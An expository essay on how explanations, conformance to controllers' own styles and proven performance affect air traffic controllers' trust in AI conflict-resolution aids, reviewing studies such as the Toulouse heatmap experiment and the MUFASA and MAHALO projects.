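Suppose aircraft A is flying north at 420 knots and aircraft B is flying west at 480 knots, at the same altitude. A is 32 nautical miles from the point where their paths cross, and B is 34. If nobody intervenes, they will pass 1.7 miles apart in a little over four minutes, far less than the five miles that controllers typically have to keep between aircraft in cruise. The aid proposes that A turn 15 degrees right, which would take it behind B, with 7.1 miles between them at the closest point.

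Designers often use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014, to organise what they could tell the controller. It adapts an account in which people understand a changing situation by perceiving its elements, grasping what these mean and projecting what will happen next. The model's three levels of information correspond to these three steps.

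| Level | Information | For the proposed turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's goal, current state and plan | Keep A and B at least five miles apart by turning A 15 degrees right now |
| 2 | The reasoning behind the plan, including constraints | B will reach the crossing point first, so A can pass behind it with a modest turn |
| 3 | The projected outcome and its uncertainty | The aircraft will pass 7.1 miles apart, or about six if the wind forecast is wrong |

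EASA's examples of what an explanation might contain include the system's goal, its usual way of reasoning, the features of the situation it took into account and any trade-off it made between safety and cost, all of which overlap with the first two levels. EASA also includes the assumptions behind the training data and the sources of the data used for the decision, which the Army model leaves out. These could matter a great deal to the controller. If the aid takes B's speed from an old flight plan and the radar shows a different speed, the aid will propose a bad turn even if its reasoning is sound.

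The model classifies information by content but does not specify how to extract it from an opaque system. One common method is a feature-importance map, which can mark influential pixels or rank the inputs in a bar chart. For this conflict, B's speed and A's distance from the crossing point might have long bars, while an aircraft 60 miles away would have almost none. A controller could see at a glance whether the aid was taking the right traffic into account. If the controller then wanted to know what is wrong with turning left, the bars would not help.

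Contrastive explanations answer such questions about why the system proposed one action and not another. A 15-degree left turn would take A in front of B with only 3.5 miles between them. A right turn of only 10 degrees would leave 5.3 miles, which is legal but allows little room for error. The aid can get these figures by simulating the alternatives, so nobody has to look inside the model. These figures therefore explain why the proposed turn is good, which may not be why the model chose it.

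A map of the solutions considered extends the comparison to many alternatives. It might show a fan of possible paths for aircraft A, coloured green where they keep enough distance and red where they do not. The colours depend on the distance threshold. With a limit of seven miles, the proposed turn would be just inside the green area, and the 10-degree turn would be red even though it keeps the required five miles. The map can also show timing, because the green area shrinks as the aircraft get closer and fewer turns remain safe.

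### The heatmap experiment

In a paper accepted in November 2025, Cartocci and colleagues tested a map of this kind on 21 expert and student controllers recruited at the French civil aviation school in Toulouse. The eleven experts had an average of 15 years' operational experience. Seven were now instructors, and four had moved into research or training roles. The ten students were in the last stage of their course and had an average age of 22.

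The system behind the displays was a genetic algorithm, a search method that repeatedly varies and recombines candidate solutions and mostly keeps the best. It scored each candidate set of flight paths on how long any conflict lasted, how long the paths were and how many turns they required. Participants saw its proposed solution in two forms.

The bare version, called BlackBox, showed the new path, the instructions in the order the controller should give them, and the smallest distance between the aircraft. The heatmap version also showed the wider range of paths that the algorithm had explored, with green areas for changes that kept aircraft more than seven miles apart and red areas for those that did not. For instance, a controller could see that one aircraft could continue straight or turn left, while two others could only turn left.

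In terms of the Army model, the bare display gave the plan and the projected outcome, and the heatmap showed alternatives as well. The experiment therefore shows what alternatives add for a controller who already has the plan and the expected separation. It leaves open how controllers would react to an aid that gave only a heading.

Each participant worked through a warm-up scenario and a measured scenario with each display, in randomised order, in a session of under 90 minutes. Afterwards they answered questions on five-point scales. They wore the EEG headset throughout, and the researchers calculated two indices from its readings. One estimates mental workload as the ratio of theta-band activity over the front of the head to alpha-band activity over the back, which tends to rise with mental effort. The other is the approach index from the previous section.

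The published sums of squares show how much of the variation in each measure was associated with the display and how much with expertise.

| Measure | Heatmap or bare solution | Expert or student |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to use | 7% (p = .048) | 25% (p = .002) |
| Expected effect on work performance | 0.3% (p = .620) | 37% (p < .001) |
| EEG workload | 1.6% (p = .034) | 3% (p = .454) |
| EEG approach index | 1% (p = .070) | 13% (p = .094) |

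Participants were more willing to use the tool when it showed the heatmap, and their workload index was lower. They did not expect the heatmap to make them faster or more accurate. Students were more willing than experts to use the tool, with or without the heatmap, and expected it to help their work more. Both questionnaire measures differed much more between students and experts than between the two displays.

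The small share for workload is compatible with its significant p-value because most of the variation in EEG readings is between individuals, while the test compares each person with themselves. The lower reading is still hard to interpret. A clear picture may have spared participants some mental arithmetic, or they may equally have checked less because the green areas looked reassuring. Speed and error data could help separate these explanations, but the researchers collected neither and list this as a limitation.

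The paper also provides less evidence about confidence than its subject suggests. The questionnaires included questions about trust in the tool, confidence in the solution and agreement with it, but the statistical tests of the responses cover only willingness to use and work performance. The evidence on trust comes from the interviews. Trust was low in both conditions, and participants blamed insufficient training and a lack of transparency.

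### Why experts preferred the bare solution

In the interviews, students generally preferred the heatmap for its clarity, though the bare solution also interested them. Experts favoured the bare solution because it resembled the tools they knew, gave one clear answer and barely disturbed the radar picture. They feared the heatmap would clutter the screen, hide important information and distract them from the rest of the traffic. Yet they also said they needed more explainability before they could have confidence in such a tool.

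This seems to conflict with the questionnaires, in which the heatmap raised willingness to use and the effect did not differ significantly between experts and students (p = .427). The results may differ because the questions did. Neither of the two statements used to score willingness mentions live traffic, whereas in the interviews participants considered the heatmap more valuable for training and planning, where there is time to study it, than for real-time control. An expert could therefore want the heatmap in the simulator but only the solution at the radar screen. This would also explain why experts asked for more explanation but chose the display with less. They would want to understand the algorithm before relying on it, but not to read about it while separating aircraft.

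The result for work performance also fits. Both displays presented the same solution, so participants had no obvious reason to expect better results from the heatmap, even if they found it more appealing.

The findings can also be reconciled statistically, because the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between experts and students in how they responded to the heatmap. With 21 people, a comparison of two displays has about a four-in-five chance of detecting a shift of 0.64 standard deviations, which is fairly large. A difference between the two groups would have to be about twice that size to have the same chance of being detected. A nonsignificant result from ten students and eleven experts is therefore too weak to support the paper's conclusion that the heatmap fosters willingness to use the tool whatever the user's expertise.

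The positive findings need similar care because the researchers tested the display's effect on four outcomes. The simplest correction for four tests would require a p-value below .0125, and neither .048 nor .034 meets it. Small studies also tend to exaggerate the effects they detect, since only large estimates reach significance. Cartocci and colleagues call their results exploratory and ask for replication. The study offers a reasonable hypothesis, that seeing alternatives makes controllers somewhat more willing to have such a tool, and a specific warning from experienced people about putting those alternatives on a live radar display. The warning doesn't depend on a p-value, but the views of eleven experts at one school may not represent those of controllers elsewhere, particularly those in towers, who have less time.

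According to the interviews, some controllers, especially students, began to doubt themselves when the algorithm's proposal differed from their own plan. A novice who finds an explanation persuasive might give up a sound solution for a worse one, a danger that the argument from responsibility overlooks. The experiment has no data on whether transparency helps operators refuse wrong proposals as well as accept right ones.

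Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) asked more directly when controllers want explanations. As Cartocci and colleagues summarise their work, explanations were most valuable when controllers had to document a decision or when the system's advice conflicted with their own judgement. When controllers expected the advice, an explanation was often unnecessary and could add to their mental load. This suggests that a display which explains every proposal will mostly show explanations that controllers did not ask for. The experiments by Westin, Borst and colleagues in Italy and Sweden varied the transparency of the display together with how well the proposal matched the controller's own style.

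### Explaining a learned system

A neural network that converts a traffic picture into a heading in a single pass does not produce a list of candidates that a designer can draw, as a genetic algorithm does. Designers usually have to analyse the finished network instead. Mehmeti, Gigante and Venticinque (2025) show what this analysis involves in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Assisting Air Traffic Controllers*, a conference chapter that became freely available in July 2026.

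They trained a network by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by rewards and penalties. The task was to steer one simulated aircraft across a square of airspace 40 nautical miles wide, around a circular no-fly zone in the middle. At each step the program could turn the aircraft five degrees left or right, or hold its heading. It lost 200 points for entering the zone and gained up to 200 for reaching the target on the far side. The network received six numbers: the aircraft's two coordinates, heading and distance from the target, and the two coordinates of the zone's centre. For each of the three actions it produced a value, Q, which estimates the total future reward if the program takes that action.

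The explanation is a saliency map, a form of feature-importance map. It uses the gradient of the highest of the three values with respect to the inputs:

saliency = ∂Q_max / ∂s

Here *s* is the list of six inputs. The gradient measures how much the network's best estimate would change if one input changed slightly. The researchers scaled the gradients and displayed their sizes as a bar chart for each step of the flight. In the sample flight, the bars for the no-fly zone were longest between steps 150 and 200, as the aircraft skirted the zone, and the bar for the target was the longest during the final approach. Mehmeti and colleagues interpret this as a shift in priority from safety to reaching the goal, and they expect such displays to increase trust.

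They did not test that expectation. No controllers or other operators took part, and the results section analyses the charts from one sample flight. That flight involved no second aircraft, so the program never had to resolve a conflict. The chapter shows that these charts can be produced, but not whether a controller would understand them, believe them or act differently because of them.

### Whether an explanation reflects what the model computed

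Critics object that after-the-fact explanations may not describe how the system reached its output. Cynthia Rudin argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019) that any explanation simple enough to follow must differ from the model somewhere, because one that matched it everywhere would be the model. She recommends using models that people can understand in the first place. A clear but inaccurate explanation is arguably worse than none, because it makes operators feel that they have checked the system.

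Some popular explanation methods have failed basic tests. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of image-recognition networks with random ones, which destroys everything a network has learned. Some saliency methods still produced much the same pictures, so those pictures could not have been explaining what the network had learned. Plain gradients, the kind Mehmeti and colleagues use, changed, as they should.

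Passing that test does not make their charts a sound guide to why the program chose an action. One difficulty is that the gradient shows how the inputs affect the value of the best action, while a controller wants to know why that action beat the others. Suppose that, for an input x, the network values a left turn at 50 + 2x and a right turn at 45 + 2x. The gradient with respect to x is 2, which could give x the longest bar on the chart. But x does not affect the choice, because the left turn is better by five points whatever x is. A chart of the gradient of the difference between the two values would correctly show zero for x.

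The bars for the no-fly zone have a more serious problem because, as Mehmeti and colleagues describe the task, the centre of the zone is always at the same point. Two of the network's six inputs therefore never changed during training, so the network could not learn how the right action depends on where the zone is. It could have learned to avoid the zone just from which aircraft positions led to penalties. The gradient for the zone's coordinates can still be large, because it depends on weights that training never tested with the zone anywhere else. A controller who saw those bars rise would naturally conclude that the program tracks the zone's position and would steer around a zone in a different place. The experiment does not support that conclusion, which could lead the controller to accept a wrong proposal.

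EASA's concept paper includes a one-sentence requirement that developers ensure each explanation is valid. It suggests how developers might comply with most of its other requirements on explanation, but not with this one.

Supporters of explanation have two good replies. One is that the objection applies more to some kinds of explanation than to others. When an aid shows that a left turn would leave 3.5 miles between aircraft A and B, anyone can check that claim with a trajectory calculation, regardless of how the network arrived at the right turn it proposed. A controller who is responsible for separation mainly needs to know that the proposed turn is safe and that the alternatives are worse, and can learn both from simulated outcomes. But those outcomes can't show whether the aid will go wrong on the next conflict. To judge that, the controller would need to know how the aid works.

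The other reply is to build systems whose records are the explanation. The heatmap comes close because it displays candidates that the algorithm evaluated, but it is an edited record. The designers smoothed the paths into areas and filtered out candidates they considered less relevant. A genetic algorithm also concentrates its search around good solutions, so an uncoloured part of the map may be unexplored rather than unsafe. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) goes further, with an agent that classifies each conflict, picks a strategy from a ranked library and modifies the flight plans to match. Controllers can move back and forth along a timeline of these steps and see which strategy the agent selected and what it changed. The designers intend this for training and review after a scenario, which matches what the experts in Toulouse thought explanations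 were good for.

Displays of an agent's working seem to help controllers find faults in it. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers thought aloud while watching two agents, Hawk and Falcon, manage a simulated sector. The display marked which aircraft each agent treated as relevant to a decision. Controllers noticed that Hawk was guarding against a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one when the difference was only 12 knots, or one mile every five minutes, which one of them called "basically nothing". They concluded that Hawk was too cautious about aircraft following one another. These were informal sessions in which the controllers watched and were not responsible for the traffic, but they checked the agent's reasons and judged them, as operators need to do according to the argument from responsibility. They had good grounds to doubt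 Hawk, and a controller with that doubt would probably accept fewer of its proposals in such situations.

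## The view that proposals should match the operator's own way of working

Controllers seem to want explanations mainly when an aid disagrees with them, so a designer could try to reduce the disagreement instead of explaining it. The human-factors researchers Carl Westin, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn have made the fullest case for this approach, which they call strategic conformance. Westin's thesis defines strategic conformance as the degree to which an aid's problem-solving style matches the individual user's.

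The conflict between the northbound aircraft A and the westbound aircraft B has several reasonable solutions. Under the international right-of-way rule, A should give way because B is on its right. Many controllers disregard the rule and turn either aircraft behind the other, because they can then mostly stop watching the pair. Others turn both slightly to share the detour. An algorithm typically picks the solution that adds the least distance or fuel, while controllers tend to look for one that takes little effort and monitoring. There is no agreed standard for which solution is best.

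A controller who has already thought of turning A behind B can immediately recognise that plan when the aid proposes it. The controller will probably also assume that the aid reasoned similarly, much as people infer a colleague's reasoning from the colleague's actions. This assumption may be false, since a neural network and a person can produce the same heading through unrelated processes. But it makes the proposal feel understandable without a heatmap or written explanation, which is why Westin expects a conforming aid to need less explaining.

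Conformance should matter most when an aid is new. Operators learn to trust a system through use, but they may not start using one they don't yet trust, and familiar-looking proposals could persuade them to try it. Westin's example is the User Request Evaluation Tool, an American conflict-detection aid that did not fit controllers' existing procedures. Controllers found its advice too slow and used it mostly to replace paper flight strips and amend routes.

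The approach depends on each controller solving similar conflicts in a consistent way, because otherwise there is no style to match. Controllers must also differ from one another, or one standard design would suit them all.

### Replays of controllers' own solutions

When Westin, Borst and Hilburn began, nobody could build an aid that reliably reproduced an individual controller's style, so they simulated one. Their experiment was part of MUFASA, a project in the European air traffic research programme SESAR. The participants were sixteen controllers from Shannon in Ireland, who had 2.5 years' experience on average and included three trainees. They first solved conflicts by hand in two-minute traffic scenes that ran at four times normal speed.

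About two weeks later, the same controllers faced the same conflicts with an "automated" aid. Half of its proposals were replays of that controller's own earlier solutions. The other half were a colleague's solutions, chosen because they involved a different aircraft, type of manoeuvre or direction. The researchers rotated the scenes and renamed the waypoints, and no controller reported recognising a replay. The controllers were told that every proposal was safe but might not be the best, and they had 15 seconds to accept or reject each one.

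Controllers accepted 75.0 percent of their own solutions and 56.6 percent of their colleagues'. They also agreed more with their own and responded to them faster, in 4.9 seconds against 5.9. *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013), an early conference paper, had reported the same pattern. The published counts differ by three proposals, which doesn't affect the argument. A rate of 75.0 percent means that controllers rejected 64 of 256 replays of their own work, but another chapter of the thesis gives 76.2 percent. That fits the 61 rejections, or 23.8 percent, reported on *MUFASA 2*, TU Delft's web page for the follow-up project.

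Traffic affected acceptance about as much as conformance did. Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of proposals in heavy traffic and 57.0 percent in light traffic. Westin first suggests that busy controllers may have accepted proposals before fully evaluating them, but later in the thesis argues that they evaluated them adequately and that controllers with time to spare tried out alternatives. The acceptance rates can't show which explanation is right, because every proposal was safe and accepting it was right whether or not the controller had evaluated it carefully.

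The comparison between controllers' own solutions and their colleagues' also has a weakness that the thesis does not discuss. Suppose that 12 of the 16 controllers would turn aircraft A and the other four would turn aircraft B. Each controller's contrasting proposal has to come from the other group, so turning B makes up three quarters of the colleagues' proposals but only a quarter of the controllers' own. If turning A is the better solution, controllers will accept more of their own proposals even if they do not care about resemblance. This could have affected the results, because Westin acknowledges that the geometry of the conflicts favoured some solutions, and nearly all the controllers shared the same style in one of the four basic scenes. A better test would compare how often the same proposal was accepted by controllers who had chosen it earlier and by those who had not.

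### Why controllers rejected their own solutions

In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance* (2015), Westin, Borst and Hilburn investigated three possible reasons why controllers had rejected about a quarter of their own plans. Controllers may solve the same conflict differently from one occasion to the next, they may resist advice from a machine or from anyone, or the display may not have let them see why the proposal made sense. The study included fourteen Swedish controllers, nine trainees and five experienced.

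To measure consistency, the researchers had all 14 controllers solve the same right-angle conflict four times, hidden among other scenes. They then classified the solutions in several ways, such as which aircraft the controller moved first and whether that aircraft passed in front of or behind the other. Controllers counted as consistent on a classification if they made the same choice in at least three of the four repetitions, and all 14 did so on at least one classification. This is a weak test, because someone who chose between "in front" and "behind" by tossing a coin would pass it 62.5 percent of the time. Eleven controllers passed it on this choice, against about nine expected from coin tosses. Ten controllers made the same choice all four times on at least one classification, which is better evidence of consistency. A coin-tosser would do that only one time in eight on any single either-or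 choice, although several classifications give several chances.

Westin's thesis combined these data with those from Shannon, for 30 controllers in all. The controllers were fairly consistent about the broad plan, such as whether to pass in front or behind, but inconsistent about the details, such as whether to turn left or right and by how many degrees. An aid could therefore copy a controller's usual plan and still propose a turn that the controller would not make that day.

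Designers also cannot find out a controller's style just by asking. Seven of the 14 controllers consistently had the northbound aircraft pass behind the westbound one. In the questionnaire afterwards, nobody named that as their preference, and four people named the opposite.

In the test of resistance to machines, the five experienced controllers saw proposals labelled as coming from either automation or another controller. They accepted 19 of 20, which left almost no room for the label to affect acceptance. Two of the five said that they had accepted proposals they disagreed with, and one participant commented that there was "no reason to distrust them". The controllers rated the supposedly human proposals as more like their own solutions, although the proposals under the two labels were the same. How closely a proposal seems to match the controller's own solution may therefore depend partly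 on who the controller thinks made it.

The nine trainees tested two displays. One showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed safe combinations of heading and speed. The trainees said the fuller display made the proposals easier to understand, but they accepted the same number with each. They accepted 14 of the 18 proposals based on their own style (77.8 percent) and 12 of the 18 others (66.7 percent), a difference that was not statistically significant. The fuller display also tended to make trainees change aircraft speed more often. A style recorded on one display may therefore not match how the controller works on another, which would be a problem for any aid that a control centre introduces along with new screens.

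Inconsistency is the most likely explanation for the rejections, though the tests of the other two explanations were too small to rule them out. Westin also suggests that controllers may have decided some of their plans were poor, since the scenes continued after each solution and they saw how the plans turned out. If so, they rejected their own solutions because they had learned from the results, and an aid trained on their past work would keep proposing plans they no longer thought were good.

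### Personal, group and optimised proposals

Seven years after the follow-up, a successor project called MAHALO used models instead of replays. This was the study in Italy and Sweden that supplied the five-way scale of responses. Westin and colleagues first had the controllers solve 36 conflicts by hand, in six scenes repeated six times each. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an automated agent in 18 runs, which covered every combination of three kinds of proposal, three displays and two conflicts. The analysis excludes two of the 34 controllers because the researchers found errors in their data, which leaves 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden.

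The group proposals came from the image-reading neural network that the team trained on controllers' pooled solutions. For Sweden, the team enlarged the training set to 1,296 solutions, including the Italian ones.

For the personal proposals, the researchers tried to train a separate network for each controller, but they had too little data, and the networks were unstable and performed poorly. They instead built each personal model by hand from the patterns that recurred in the controller's six solutions to a given conflict. This was difficult because, although a few controllers did the same thing every time, most varied in which aircraft they moved, which way they turned it and how much separation they left. MAHALO therefore tested how controllers might respond to personalised AI without producing an AI system that could personalise.

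An algorithm generated the optimised proposals without regard to the controllers' habits. It treats other aircraft like electrical charges that repel the aircraft being guided, and the destination like a charge that attracts it. A reinforcement-learning program adjusted the algorithm's target separation and how far ahead it looked, to keep aircraft apart with the smallest detour.

Controllers at the two sites responded differently to the three kinds of proposal. The table shows their typical response where acceptance differed significantly across the conditions.

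| Site and angle between the aircraft | Personal | Group | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy, 68 degrees | Nudged | Nudged | Accepted as given |
| Sweden, 68 degrees | Accepted as given | Often nudged or adjusted | Often nudged |
| Sweden, 134 degrees | Accepted as given | Accepted as given | Often nudged or adjusted |

In the fourth case, the 134-degree conflict in Italy, acceptance did not differ significantly. Only the Swedish results favour personal proposals. The support is also weaker than the table suggests, because after correction for multiple tests only two direct comparisons of acceptance were significant, both between group and optimised proposals. Personal proposals did better on agreement. In Sweden, controllers agreed with them significantly more than with group proposals in the 68-degree conflict, and more than with optimised proposals in the 134-degree one.

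The difference between the sites probably has more to do with the optimised proposals than with the controllers' nationality. The proposals differed because the program had different options to choose from at each site. In Italy it proposed an early turn of about 15 degrees that would leave 6.6 or 7.7 miles between the aircraft, depending on the conflict. In Sweden its proposals came more than a minute later and aimed for about 10.5 miles. Controllers liked the early proposals with small separations and disliked the late ones with large separations. A good machine-made proposal can evidently compete with one made by hand to imitate the controller's own style.

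Supporters of conformance could argue that the Italian result supports their view. In the 68-degree conflict, Italian controllers rated the optimised proposals as more similar to their own solutions than the personal ones, and the difference was significant on the simplest display. Perhaps the personal models copied the controllers badly and the optimised proposals matched them better. But controllers gave this rating after responding to the proposal, and people may judge a proposal to be like their own because they approve of it. The study with the two labels found that similarity ratings can differ even when the proposals are identical. If conformance means whatever controllers say resembles their own work, the theory that they accept conforming proposals becomes very hard to refute, so a fair test has to measure the match from recorded behaviour.

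### When more detail lowers acceptance

The simplest of MAHALO's three displays showed a line for the proposed heading. The next added a diagram of the headings and speeds that would lead to a conflict. The fullest also included a text explanation, which gave the aid's target distance between the two aircraft.

The amount of information displayed had no significant main effect on controllers' responses, though acceptance and agreement tended to be lower with fuller displays. Westin and colleagues had expected fuller displays to improve responses. In the 134-degree conflict in Italy, agreement with group proposals rose as the display became fuller, while agreement with personal and optimised proposals fell.

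The researchers' explanation is that detail helps controllers see when they disagree with a proposal. Suppose a controller likes to leave about seven miles between aircraft, and the aid proposes a turn that will leave 10.5. A line on the radar screen gives only a rough idea of the result, so the controller may well accept the turn. Once the text states 10.5 miles, the controller can see that the turn is wider than necessary and will probably reduce it.

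To check this, the researchers split the controllers at each site in half by how close their usual separation was to the optimised proposal's target. With the fullest display, in the 134-degree conflict in Italy, the closer half accepted the proposals more readily and typically left the planned separation unchanged, while the other half typically changed it by 2.57 miles. In Sweden, the corresponding changes were 1.05 and 3.24 miles. A less expected result from the 68-degree conflict in Italy is also consistent with this view. With only the heading line, the half further from the proposal agreed with it more. With the full text, they agreed with it less, though this difference was not significant.

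The researchers noticed the split in controllers' separation distances while analysing the data. They ran 84 tests, covering seven measures, two sites, two conflicts and three displays. About four would be significant by chance alone. Eleven were significant, ten of them in the expected direction. The general pattern is probably real, but any one of these results could be due to chance.

The fuller display may have worked even if it lowered acceptance. A controller who trims a 10.5-mile separation to seven miles has used the information to shorten the detour while keeping it safe. Westin and colleagues conclude that transparency should aim to help operators decide whether a proposal suits the situation, and that better understanding will not necessarily raise agreement. This is close to what the European regulator asks of explanations. A developer who judges displays by acceptance rates may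 therefore choose the one that gives operators the least information.

*Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023) goes further, concluding from the same project that controllers do not need transparency as long as the system does the right thing. It sorts aids by whether the controller thinks the proposal is right and whether the controller understands it. When the reason for a proposal is not visible, it calls the aid "stupid" if the proposal seems strange and merely "confusing" if it seems right. It reports that MAHALO found the greatest benefits with the confusing kind, where proposals were personalised and transparency was low.

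That conclusion is stronger than the results, since personal proposals did not do better in Italy. It also assumes that the system is doing the right thing, which is what an operator most needs to find out. A proposal's resemblance to the controller's own plan is evidence of this only if that plan was sound. In an experiment without deliberately unsafe proposals, controllers risk nothing by treating "what I would have done" as "right", but doing so at work might be risky.

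### What a conforming aid gives up

An aid that copies its operator will also copy the operator's mistakes, as Westin, Borst and Hilburn concede in their 2015 paper. Suppose a controller habitually turns aircraft behind the conflicting traffic without checking for a third aircraft climbing through the same level. A model trained on that controller's record may learn the habit and propose the same turn, which the controller will recognise and accept within seconds. An aid with a different method is useful partly because it can make different mistakes. It would be more likely to propose something else, and the disagreement might prompt the controller to check again.

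Westin's thesis reproduces a counter-argument from Barry Kirwan and Mary Flynn, who studied controllers' strategies for Eurocontrol. They argued that people will more easily notice a malfunction in an aid that normally behaves like a good controller. This similarity should help people catch faults that make a proposal look strange, such as a turn towards the other aircraft, but it will not help them catch a wrong proposal that looks familiar.

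None of these experiments was designed to include wrong proposals. This gap matters more for this approach than for most, because familiarity could raise acceptance of good and bad proposals alike. Westin treats this risk as an ethical problem, warning that personalised systems can influence trust and acceptance "independent from the system's actual performance and reliability". *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches in Air Traffic Control* (2025), which reviews 16 papers, reports that research on aids for controllers has still given over-trust little attention.

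Copying controllers' own strategies can also miss better solutions, because the aid cannot find a shorter route that the controller never considers. Kirwan and Flynn argue that automation offers no advantage if its solutions come from those strategies. This slightly overstates the problem, since an aid that proposes the controller's own plan ten seconds sooner saves work. Cocchioni and colleagues accept that copying can miss better solutions and recommend that developers check personalised aids against performance targets as well as controllers' preferences.

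Personal styles may also hinder teamwork. Controllers often work in pairs and regularly hand traffic over to one another, so each needs to follow what the other is doing. Control centres therefore train them to harmonise their methods. An aid that reinforced each controller's habits would work against this training, and a controller taking over a sector might inherit half-finished plans in somebody else's style.

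The practical obstacle is collecting enough data on each operator. *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches* describes work by Guleria and colleagues, who recorded more than 570 conflicts to model two controllers, and their models predicted only changes of heading. An aid that also proposed climbs, descents and speed changes would need more data. Van Rooijen and colleagues trained personal models for 12 novices and found that these predicted each person's choices better than a pooled model, but worked best for the most consistent people. A personalized aid would therefore serve some controllers much better than others.

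MUFASA avoided this obstacle by replaying the controller's own earlier solution to the same conflict. A working aid would have to predict what the controller would do in a conflict the controller has never seen. That may be feasible for two aircraft in cruise, but controllers may have no settled style for handling five aircraft converging around a storm, which is where they most need help.

### Adjustable and blended proposals

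Westin and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the system optimises its proposals within limits that the controller sets. Separation distance is their leading candidate for an adjustable setting. A controller who wants seven miles would enter seven, and the aid would look for the shortest detour that keeps the aircraft at least that far apart. The control centre could fix a minimum so that nobody could set the aid to propose something unsafe. Such a setting needs no training data, and a controller can correct it quickly if it is wrong.

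A distance setting would still capture only part of a controller's style. The 30 controllers in Westin's analysis were most consistent about the broad plan, such as whether an aircraft should pass in front or behind, which a distance setting doesn't specify. Preferred distances may also change during a shift. Westin cites research in which controllers aimed for different separations depending on their workload. Cocchioni and colleagues are enthusiastic about personalisation but say that imitation should not be the main objective. They would have the system look for the best solution, adapt it to the controller's preferences where possible, and explain its proposal when it departs from them. The aid would then give reasons mainly when the controller is likely to want them.

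Guleria and colleagues tested another compromise, according to *A Survey on Personalized Conflict Resolution Approaches*. Their system generates several candidates between the controller's usual solution and the one with the shortest travel time. It gives each candidate a score for conformance and a score for efficiency, and proposes the one with the highest weighted total:

total = w × conformance + (1 − w) × efficiency

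The weight w runs from 0, for pure efficiency, to 1, for pure imitation. Suppose the controller's usual turn scores 1.0 for conformance and 0.4 for efficiency, the most efficient turn scores 0.3 and 1.0, and a turn between them scores 0.8 on both. With w at 0.5, the totals are 0.70, 0.65 and 0.80, so the system proposes the turn in between. Controllers in the test were most accepting of the conforming proposals, slightly less so of the blended ones, and least accepting of the purely efficient ones. If that result holds, an aid could recover some of the lost efficiency while reducing acceptance only slightly.

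Guleria and colleagues also compared two controllers closely. The more consistent controller accepted the other's solution only when it looked identical to the one they would have chosen. The second controller, who had less radar experience, sometimes adopted the first's solutions because they seemed more efficient. Westin also expected conformance to matter most to experts with settled strategies. The larger experiments do not clearly show this pattern. The effect was clearest among the Shannon controllers, who had 2.5 years' experience on average, while results were mixed among the MAHALO controllers, who averaged about 21 years in Italy and 16 in Sweden. The experiments differed in too many other ways for this to be strong evidence against the idea, but it is still only a hypothesis.

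Westin, Borst and Hilburn suggested in 2015 that an aid could also change over time, conforming closely to controllers' own style when a control centre first introduced it and then moving gradually towards better solutions as they came to trust it. The proposal is untested, and the survey still lists it as an opportunity for future work. It also has another difficulty. After months with a conforming aid, a controller has good evidence that it agrees with them but hardly any evidence about how good its proposals are when it disagrees. If the aid then begins to depart from the controller's style, the controller will be trusting its new proposals because they agreed with its earlier ones. Telling controllers about the change and explaining the first departures would at least let them judge the new proposals on their merits.

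A shared library of strategies would avoid the need to model individual operators. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* proposes extending its agent's library by having controllers watch the agent's solutions and either accept them as operationally sound or describe what they would have preferred. This procedure has not yet been tested. Because the agent shows its steps, controllers could object to its reasoning as well as to the turn it proposes. Controllers would have a say in how the aid works while they have time to argue about it, and colleagues could challenge a bad habit before it entered the library.

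## The view that confidence comes from proven performance and experience

Controllers may care less about an aid's reasoning or style than about whether it works. Europe's air traffic flow managers already depend on CASA, an opaque Eurocontrol algorithm. When too many flights are heading for the same airspace, it decides how long each one must wait on the ground. Valle, Lema and colleagues call it a black box that flow managers trust because it solves the problem (*Transparency & Explainability in higher levels of automation in the ATM domain*).

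Most people rely on things they do not understand. Passengers cannot explain an autopilot, and patients take medicines that even their doctors could not fully explain. They do so because they have seen such things work and know that an accountable organisation has tested them. Lee and See describe how contracts, legal procedures and formal rules can support trust, because they constrain behaviour and give people some recourse. They also argue that trust guides reliance when a system is too complex to understand completely. On this view, a controller needs to know how well the aid performs and who has checked it, and can leave the details of how the network computes a 15-degree turn to its engineers.

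Britain's Short-Term Conflict Alert, which warns controllers that two aircraft may soon get too close, entered service in March 1996 after extensive trials. Regular evaluations and surveys of controllers followed. According to Kelly and colleagues, the reports on it dealt with nuisance alerts, training and whether the alert worked as a safety net, and none used the word "trust". Controllers came to rely on such alerts despite known reliability problems. Kelly and colleagues concluded that controllers will trust a tool if they understand its limitations and clearly see its benefits. Controllers can learn those limitations through experience, without an explanation of the algorithm.

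Tools did less well in two European simulations of the 1990s. In one, a planning tool sometimes had one aircraft climb in front of another. The plan was safe, but the controllers who had to carry it out expected a loss of separation and watched those aircraft closely. The organisers cited mistrust of the tools' accuracy as one reason they did not see the capacity gains they had expected. In the other simulation, the system's information about conflicts was sometimes missing or contradictory, and controllers tended to go back to working as they would without the system.

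### How trust falls after a fault and recovers

*Trust in automation. Part II* (1996) reports some of the best-known experiments on trust in machines, which Muir and Moray ran in a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. Milk flowed from a vat through a pump to a heater. Milk at the right temperature counted as output, overheated milk went to waste, and underheated milk returned to the vat. Operators tried to pasteurise as much milk as possible, and could run the pump by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. Muir and Moray made the pump deliver the wrong amount, or made its display show the wrong amount, and asked operators to rate their trust.

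Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even when it had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Apart from a few exceptions, trust changed very little with experience. The main experiment had only six participants, all male engineering students.

In *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (2020), Jieun Lee repeated the experiment twice, with twelve students each time. In the first replication, the pump delivered exactly what the operator requested, 10 percent too much, or an amount that varied randomly around the target. The display could be wrong in the same ways. Average trust was 83 out of 100 when the display was accurate and 75 when its errors were random. Pumping 10 percent too much cut the plant's score by about four points but did not significantly lower trust.

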